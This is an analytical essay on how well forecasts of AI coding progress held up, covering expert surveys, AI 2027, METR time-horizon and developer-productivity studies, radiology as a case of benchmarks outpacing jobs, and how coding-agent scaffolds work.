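The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% by 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure of 33% soon after the survey closed.

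The percentages make that error look worse than it was. A reader of the results pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 14% means about two and 33% means five. Before GPT-5.2, four models had solved one problem each, three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI systems had already solved. The experts were still too cautious, but two problems are weak evidence about expert judgment.

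The panel's next coding forecast, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026, is easier to assess. The institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would record by the end of the year. The longest on record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the general public. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth that the experts expected by the end of the year had happened before the survey closed.

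The panel's forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or just over four months. That figure is for 50% horizons, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the two trends as very similar. At the faster rate, the panel should have expected nearly six hours by the end of the year.

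The experts' longer forecast is harder to defend. Their median date for a system reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, but even with a seven-month doubling time, that would happen in the autumn of 2027. The superforecasters said 2028, which is much closer to the trend. The experts may have had specific reasons to expect a slowdown, or, like many of the respondents who misjudged Cybench, they may never have extrapolated the existing trend.

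### A statistical model

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecast coding scores with two equations. They measured general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The ratings work like those of chess players. The first equation is a straight line through the best models at each date:

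ability = a × release date + b

The second turns ability into a benchmark score through an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c × ability + d)))

The data determine the values of a, b, c and d. On an S-curve, equal gains in ability add less to a score as it nears the top. Three equal steps might take it from 50% to 73%, then to 88% and then to 95%. Using two equations helps because a new benchmark has few results to learn from, while nearly every leading model has an Arena rating.

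The researchers tested the method by forecasting the scores of 38 models on six other benchmarks as if from earlier dates. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. But some of these tests looked only two months ahead, so they give little reason to trust a forecast for the following year.

The researchers made separate forecasts for two levels of *elicitation*, the effort put into prompts, scaffold and computing budget to get the best performance from a model. Their low-elicitation agent could use a command line, run Python and edit files, and it stopped after 50 messages. It attempted each task once, without instructions tailored to the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in this scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. The high-elicitation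 forecast also drew on the best public results.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | Record at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about 6 points too high, almost the same error as the survey's. The researchers expected the score to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. If a system can score only about 84% without memorised answers, a score of 90% would be a sign of memorisation.

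A fair test of the 54% forecast needs an agent as simple as the forecasters' own. The benchmark's maintainers have one, mini-SWE-agent, which gives every model only a command line. They ran it on the current models in February 2026, and Willison valued the results because they were not reported by the AI companies themselves. The best reported score was 76.8%, almost 23 points above the forecast.

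This agent only partly fits the definition of low elicitation. Its scaffold is even simpler than the one Pimpale and colleagues built, but they also excluded the extra computation that reasoning models use, and by 2026 the leading models routinely reasoned at length. The 76.8% therefore shows that the forecast was a poor guide to what a plain agent could do by 2026, but not that the equations would have failed for the kind of model Pimpale and colleagues described. They had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low, and the results on Cybench and RE-Bench suggest that they were right.

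The forecast also implied that a 33-point gap would remain between plain and elaborate agents. The gap between their best reported scores was about 4 points.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The group included dated numbers so that it could check the story later. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the story. A grade of 100% means on schedule, and 50% means half as fast.

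The authors graded their own predictions at about 65% overall. They grouped the predictions by subject before averaging, because they care more about what AI systems can do than about the computers they run on. Counting each prediction equally gives higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

AI 2027's forecast for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was among its least accurate. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. It did better on revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for OpenAI when the actual figure was about $20 billion. AI 2027 also forecast the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was either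 104% or 66% of what was predicted. The higher figure compares METR's results with a typical run of the forecasters' model, and the lower one compares them with the published graph, which contained an error.

The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule. They had predicted that coding agents would start to work like employees, and that agents in general would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Descriptive predictions like these are easier to get right than numerical ones because the grader has more room to decide what counts.

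The scenario's later events depend most on its prediction of how much AI speeds up AI research. It predicted that research on algorithms and software would go 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and in early 2026 its authors graded this as behind schedule. By November, progress looked faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR investigation inside Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concludes that reality is now several months ahead of the scenario.

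Naam reaches the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses OpenAI's data on the length of real research tasks that its AI completes 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than projected in *AI 2027* or by extensions of METR's trend.

Both could be right, because METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks that a computer can score, while Naam describes everyday work with no clear test of success. They also rely on data from different companies, and before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Estimates of the speed-up in coding alone vary just as much. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites figures from 1.04 times, in a METR study, to 4 times, in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The grade for this prediction therefore depends mostly on which study the grader trusts.

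### Ajeya Cotra's 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025, although her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark. She forecast $17 billion in revenue. On 14 January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

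The longest time horizon measured by then was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend would have given a forecast of somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. The 131-day doubling time that METR published two weeks later would have given about 31 hours, which is well within her range.

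In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra said she no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail at half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by then. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months would take about three doublings, which is faster than even the recent trend.

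Little evidence supported such a large change. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end is close to the January figure for Opus 4.5. Only 19 of the tasks were longer than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra was also impressed that agents had written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, but she noted that these projects had unusually precise specifications.

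It may never be clear whether Cotra's original forecast was right. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and her median was above that limit. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. The longer tasks make it possible to measure a horizon above 24 hours, but Cotra's forecast was about the earlier tasks. She had expected METR to change its tasks and had decided not to worry about it.

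Cotra also doubts that time horizons remain meaningful at such lengths. Unlike an hour of debugging, a month-long project can often be split into parts that several people or agents can do at once. A system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much longer projects by dividing them up, and its time horizon would rise sharply without a comparable gain in skill.

In August she checked ten other forecasts she had made in January. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on schedule in video and organising events, and she knew of no AI system that had planned a wedding from beginning to end. She had therefore underestimated progress most clearly in software and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer.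 This fits the view that verifiability drives progress, although she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI systems.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that AI might be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months, though programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it.

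The deadline for Dario Amodei's prediction passed in September. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* (2025) interpreted the prediction as covering the whole industry and concluded that it was wrong. The best figures came from large technology companies. Google said in late 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and Microsoft's chief executive estimated his company's share at 20% to 30% in April 2025.

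Amodei defended the prediction by citing Anthropic's own use of AI. In September he said its AI, Claude, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams but not uniformly.

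Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined this claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025). He estimated from public statements and private conversations with employees that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared programs. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share was closer to 90% if one counted all useful code, including short scripts used only once.

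| Whose code | What counts | Share in late 2025 or the latest earlier figure | Was the prediction right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole industry | New code at large companies | About 20% to 30% | No |
| All of Anthropic | Lines merged into shared programs | About 50% | No |
| All of Anthropic | All useful code, including throwaway scripts | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Possibly |
| Some teams at Anthropic | Lines merged into shared programs | About 90% | Yes |

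Greenblatt judged that the prediction was wrong on the most natural reading, even for Anthropic alone, and that it would take between 9 and 15 months to come true. Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. If the true figure was below 90%, the prediction was still unfulfilled after 14 months, although the direction was right and the share had risen a great deal. Anthropic did the count itself and has a commercial interest in a high number.

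Even a clear yes would have shown less than it appears to, because programmers produce more code when AI makes it easier to write, including code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Greenblatt guessed that engineers who got 90% of their code from AI would be less than twice as productive.

### Which methods did best

Three of the methods produced a forecast for SWE-bench Verified. The forecasts were similar, and all were too high. The survey gave 88%, the equations gave 87%, and *AI 2027* forecast 85% for a date half a year earlier. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a perfect score was possible, and many survey respondents reasoned toward a ceiling of about 90%. They could have done better by reading a sample of the problems that the best systems kept failing, which is roughly what OpenAI did a year later.

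In year-ahead forecasts for other benchmarks, the survey did best overall. It was nearly exact on RE-Bench, where the equations were far too low, and only slightly worse on Cybench. Its respondents could take o3 into account as soon as they heard about it, whereas the equations used only past models' results. When the equations are wrong, though, anyone can see which assumption failed. The expert panel did worse than the survey, but it answered different questions.

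*AI 2027* made the best revenue forecast, about 10% too low for OpenAI, while the survey's median for three companies was about half the actual figure. One good forecast for one company doesn't show that scenarios are generally better at predicting revenue. Scenarios are more useful for connecting predictions, which lets their authors work out how a delay in some would affect the rest. In *AI 2027*, AI progresses from fully automating coding to being superhuman during 2027. After grading their predictions, the authors calculated that this period would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if progress continued at about 65% of the scenario's pace, with some allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff. Their own forecasts were separate from this calculation, with one author expecting full automation of coding in 2029 and another in the early 2030s.

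Amodei's remark was the least useful forecast, because he never said whose code he meant or what counted as writing it. Anyone who made a similar claim that AI will soon write 90% of legal documents would need to specify which firms they meant, whether standard forms are included, and who counts as the author when a lawyer rewrites half of an AI draft.

The kind of quantity being forecast affected accuracy at least as much as the forecasting method. A percentage score can't exceed 100%, which limits how far a forecast can fall below the actual result. Revenue and time horizons grow exponentially, so small errors in the estimated growth rate compound. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows to 3.3 times its length in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows to 8 times its length. Forecasters disagreed about which of these rates to use for software, even though they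 had years of measurements. In a field with only two or three measurements, a one-year forecast of task length should have a range at least as wide as 3.3 to 8 times the current length.

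## Test scores, usable work and jobs

An accurate forecast of an AI system's test scores can still mislead a law firm deciding whether to hire trainees. Forecasters writing about a profession may predict that AI will pass a benchmark, that it will produce work people can use without correcting it, or that employers will replace the people who now do the work. High scores have often come years before usable work, and usable work does not always lead to job losses.

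### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience that "people should stop training radiologists now", referring to the doctors who read medical images. In the rest of the remark, quoted in Inside Story, he said it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself. Gans now distinguishes Hinton's advice about training from his prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do and who pays them.

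The prediction came true early for test results. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists in benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models.

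Hospitals got much less out of them. By one 2024 estimate, 48% of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had started using it in radiology reported a high degree of success.

American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the real increase was much smaller. Pay is still better evidence of demand than the number of posts. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* points out that the supply of radiologists is artificially limited, so a fall in demand might reduce their pay without reducing their number.

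This is partly because the tests were easier than the job. Most models answer one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows a lung nodule. Developers often train them on clear images with undisputed diagnoses, and accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a different hospital. One radiologist described a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

Trials in which doctors and software work together can also mislead. In trials in the 1990s, early software for reading mammograms helped radiologists find more cancers. The FDA approved it in 1998, and by 2010 American clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists using the software caught barely half of the cancers, while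 others reading the same films without it caught 68%. Many of those using the software seem to have assumed that films it didn't flag showed no cancer.

Law and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. The FDA sets a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* checked ten AI products and found none that patients could legally use without a licensed professional. A reader objected that regulators might have allowed this if the products worked better, which is hard to rule out. But Seth, a radiologist at an AI company, reports in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that some health-system leaders think AI could already replace large parts of radiology if the rules permitted it. Those leaders would save money if they were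 right, and Seth disagrees with them.

Even an AI that read images perfectly would do only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader of the Works in Progress article replied that the typical share is probably over half, because the study counted meals as work time and included teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists don't do.

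Cheaper scans also lead doctors to order more of them. When one Canadian hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive on X-rays and 98% on CT scans. American hospitals went digital in the same years, and imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Harvey (2018), a doctor who knew the job, foresaw much of what happened. In *Why AI will not replace radiologists*, he included rising demand and the need for a responsible human among his reasons for doubting Hinton.

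Students who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have missed a well-paid career, even though he was right about the tests.

Gans finds it reassuring that radiology, a job so clearly at risk, has survived. But if radiologists kept their jobs mainly because of licences and insurers, copywriters can't expect the same, because they have neither. The radiology models were also narrow, and a model that could describe a whole image would remove one of the obstacles.

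### METR's trials with programmers

Programmers have little of this protection, since nobody needs a licence to change a program. If AI helps them less than you would expect from its test scores, the reasons must be mostly in the work itself.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 to measure how AI tools affected the speed of experienced programmers. METR recruited 16 people who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look better by splitting one job into several. When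 they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers measured the change in time as

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

and adjusted it for how hard the programmers had expected each task to be. They also collected forecasts of the result.

| Forecast or result | Change in time when AI was allowed |
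| --- | --- |
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

AI slowed the programmers down, and they did not notice. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. That mistake weakens testimony such as that of Shumer, who inferred from his own experience that programming in general had changed.

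Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes. The programmers expected too much of AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The trial was too small to show how much each cause mattered, and the researchers warned that AI might well speed up work on small new projects.

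METR started a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new programmers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR (2026) considers these results unreliable because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours without AI and two with it, and another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any task had taken.

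AI probably helps most on the missing tasks, so METR thinks the true speed-up is larger than it measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gives speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the task and the programmer. The programmers were turning down paid work to avoid working without AI, which is some evidence that it had become useful. But programmers in the first trial believed AI was helping them when it wasn't, and some people may like AI because it makes work easier rather than faster.

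### Code that passes the tests

When METR ran the first trial, the best models could fix 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python repairs. Such scores did not translate into faster work, partly because automated tests check only whether code works. The people who maintain a program also have to read the code, and they want it to fit with the rest of the program.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the difference. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models and 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before. Nearly all the AI fixes had passed the tests, and the maintainers didn't know which fixes came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would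 get 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes were merely untidy or did not follow the project's conventions, while others broke something else or did not solve the problem.

METR counted every fix that failed the tests as unacceptable, even though OpenAI found that many of the tests are unfair. But OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing. When METR's maintainers looked at failed fixes for 27 problems, they found just one where the tests had rejected good code.

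The models had one attempt each and could not respond to criticism, which a human programmer would normally do. METR expects that better prompts would fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

For an analogy with another field, the rate of improvement matters more than the size of the gap between test scores and acceptance. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR counted only models that had set a record, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. The study is good evidence that test scores overstate how much code is ready to use, but it doesn't reliably show whether they also overstate the rate of improvement.

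### More code, fewer releases

A company can change its working practices to suit AI, which a programmer in a two-hour experiment cannot do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target for each engineer to double their number of merged *pull requests* within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it.

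Developers made an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target. He and colleagues then compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Output rose about 12% when developers started using AI, and the rest of the gain came gradually as they used it more. Two stricter statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of which could have been due to chance.

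The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, so the developers do not seem to have cheated by submitting trivial changes. The researchers did not measure what the extra code was worth.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects, output rose by 12%, which was too little to distinguish from no effect. This is consistent with METR's first trial, where experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI on large, mature projects.

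The extra code also had to go through review. The company's total pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking, covering 84% of pull requests by the end. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, so quality did not collapse, but code that is hard to maintain might not cause trouble until years later.

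Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge, although they did not need more rounds of review. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for code written by AI.

He and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used broader data, from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

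| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The closer a measure is to a finished product, the smaller the gain. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero they are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. The researchers estimate it at 0.25. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the output of one stage is

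output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times the code raises it by almost 26%, and no amount of code can raise it past 26%. AI can exceed this limit only by also taking over some of the later human work.

New apps have become more common on the largest app marketplaces since mid-2025. But ratings and downloads in the first three months suggest that people did not spend more time on new apps overall. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data also exclude software that companies build for themselves, where AI could be more valuable.

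These results weaken premise 1 of the argument from software, that the measured gains are gains in the ability to do the work. The premise holds fairly well for writing code but less well for the whole job of producing software that people use. A forecast for law that starts from coding scores would therefore exaggerate progress in the same way.

### What the explanations predict for other fields

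Missing context is one explanation. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, argues that people still write their own emails, even though AI can draft one in seconds, because a good reply often depends on earlier conversations and the writer's preferences, which the AI doesn't know. If this is the main obstacle, AI will be most useful to professionals who have little prior context themselves. It will help a lawyer reading a contract from an unfamiliar company more than one who has advised the same family for 20 years. Firms could narrow the gap by writing more of this context down, even if the models stopped improving.

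If review is the bottleneck, the gain from AI depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a memo. If she can check an AI draft in three, she can produce more than three times as many memos. If checking takes eight hours because she has to reread every case the draft cites, she can produce only 25% more. Where checking takes nearly as long as writing, forecasters should expect many more drafts but only a modest rise in finished work, unless firms trust AI to do the checking too.

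Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that large projects need abilities that small tasks don't reveal. Its author helped to build the first version of Google Docs, which took about one person-year, and later led a project of about 100 person-years. The Google Docs team fixed problems as they came up, but on the larger project he had to recognise patterns across months of faults and plan changes over several years, using knowledge from earlier parts of the work. An agent that forgets each task after finishing it would never acquire that knowledge.

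He estimated that the 50% time horizon, then about two hours, would have to double about 16 times to reach 100 person-years. That would happen around 2035 if it doubled every seven months, or in the early 2030s if it doubled every four. METR's estimate of 12 hours in February 2026 leaves 14 doublings, which gives dates of about 2034 and late 2030. AI would then succeed at tasks of that length only half the time, so dependable work would come later. A reader replied that even major AI research projects rarely last more than nine months and are easy to divide up. Under this argument, a long lawsuit or a corporate merger would therefore be automated late, and a tenancy agreement much earlier.

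Liability could limit the use of AI in medicine, law or auditing for years, even if its work were excellent, because a licensed person would still have to sign it. Use could then rise abruptly if a regulator or an insurer changed one rule, without any jump in test scores to help forecasters predict it. Software is a poor guide to this pattern because programmers rarely have to sign for their work in the same way.

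The effect on jobs also depends on demand. Doctors ordered more scans when scans became faster, and people might consult lawyers more often if advice were cheaper. But a company that needs one audit a year will not buy more when the price falls, so auditors could lose work even if their AI is no better than the AI radiologists use.

### Whether the gap is only a delay

Optimists can accept all these obstacles and still argue that they only delay the effect. AI slowed METR's returning programmers by 19% in the first trial and saved them 18% of their time in the second, although only ten of the original 16 returned and the two confidence intervals overlap. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the effect of AI grew from about 1.5 times after three months of use to 2 times after nine. They compare this with office computers, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised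 their work and trained their staff.

Epoch AI has more recent evidence from 41 regular contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, the contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of work on 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on 8% a year later. Nearly all of the rise came in 2026. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers would never have written some of this code by hand.

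The delay theory therefore looks plausible for software. It fits radiology less well, because most of the benefit had still not arrived eight years after CheXNet, and the mammography software never produced the benefits expected from its trials. In 2018, after 17 years, the American government stopped paying doctors extra to use that software.

Anyone who calls the gap a delay should say how long it will last, because otherwise no result could prove them wrong. A forecaster could predict, for example, that law firms will send out AI-drafted contracts without a lawyer's corrections within three years of AI matching lawyers on a contract benchmark. Evidence from software supports a lag of about three years for new, self-contained work. Radiology suggests allowing at least a decade for work that a licensed professional must sign.

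## What scaffolds add to a model

The second premise of the argument from software is that forecasters can identify what caused the gains. Companies have improved both the models and the scaffolds of coding agents. Lawyers and accountants can use a better model as soon as it comes out, but a scaffold for searching and testing programs doesn't help them until somebody builds a counterpart for contracts or ledgers.

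### One run on a software bug

Suppose someone reports that the monthly order list on a bookshop's website is missing orders from the last day of the month. A model on its own can only turn text into text, so it could suggest a fix but could not open the shop's files or check that the fix works. The scaffold carries out those actions.

The scaffold first copies the program into an isolated environment, where mistakes do no harm. It then sends the model the report, some general instructions and a list of commands. The model answers with a command to search the program for the word "month". The scaffold runs the search and returns the matches, or only the first 50 if there are thousands.

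One match is a line that keeps only orders dated before the last day of the month. The model writes a new line that keeps orders dated before the first of the next month, which it finds by adding one to the month's number. The scaffold puts this line into the file. The model then writes a command to run the program's tests, and one fails with the error that month 13 does not exist. The scaffold returns the error to the model, which adds a rule that January follows December, and the tests pass. When the model writes that it has finished, the scaffold saves the changes and stops.

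The model keeps no memory between commands, so the scaffold sends it a record of the run so far each time. Once that record is too long for the model to take in, the scaffold has to shorten it. If the scaffold drops the wrong part, the model may repeat a search or try a repair that has already failed.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six jobs. The table matches them to the bookshop run.

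| Step | What the model writes | What the scaffold supplies | Job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the report | A first command | The report, instructions and list of commands | Context |
| Search the files | A search command | The matches, cut to a manageable length | Observation |
| Edit | A new line of code | The change to the file | Action |
| Run the tests | A test command | A time limit, and the decision to continue or stop | Control |
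| Read the error and revise | A corrected line | The error message and the record of earlier steps | State |
| Finish | A statement that the work is done | Final checks and limits on what the agent may touch | Verification and governance |

### SWE-agent

Programmers' tools suit people, who can skim a 5,000-line file for the part they need. When a model runs a command that prints the whole file, its limited context window fills with text unrelated to the bug it is trying to fix. SWE-agent, a scaffold from 2024, gave models commands designed for them. Guo and colleagues credit it with the first experimental evidence that redesigning the model's interface could raise SWE-bench scores substantially without changing the model.

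The same project later produced mini-SWE-agent, the plain command-line scaffold that came within about four points of the record in February 2026. Current models can evidently use ordinary commands for much of what earlier models needed special tools to do. Extra tools can even lower performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

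### Comparisons that hold the model fixed

To find out what a scaffold contributes, researchers can run one model in several scaffolds. Three studies from 2026 seem to give incompatible answers.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest differences between scaffolds, based on the public results of 134 systems on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 problems across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 had a range of 19.8 points across eight scaffolds. By comparison, the best system on the leaderboard scored 8.8 points higher than the thirtieth.

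Teams chose to submit these results, so a good scaffold may also reflect a team that worked harder. Scaffolds also change while keeping the same name. Liu and colleagues found five cases in which a team submitted the same model in the same scaffold more than once, and the scores typically differed by 27 problems.

METR measures most of its time horizons with two scaffolds of its own. The simpler one, ReAct, runs one command, shows the model the result and repeats. The other, Triframe, asks several copies of the model to propose the next command and several more to rate the proposals, then runs the highest-rated one. Critics doubted the time horizons because they thought Claude Code and Codex, the agents Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers, would do much better, so METR ran its own experiment.

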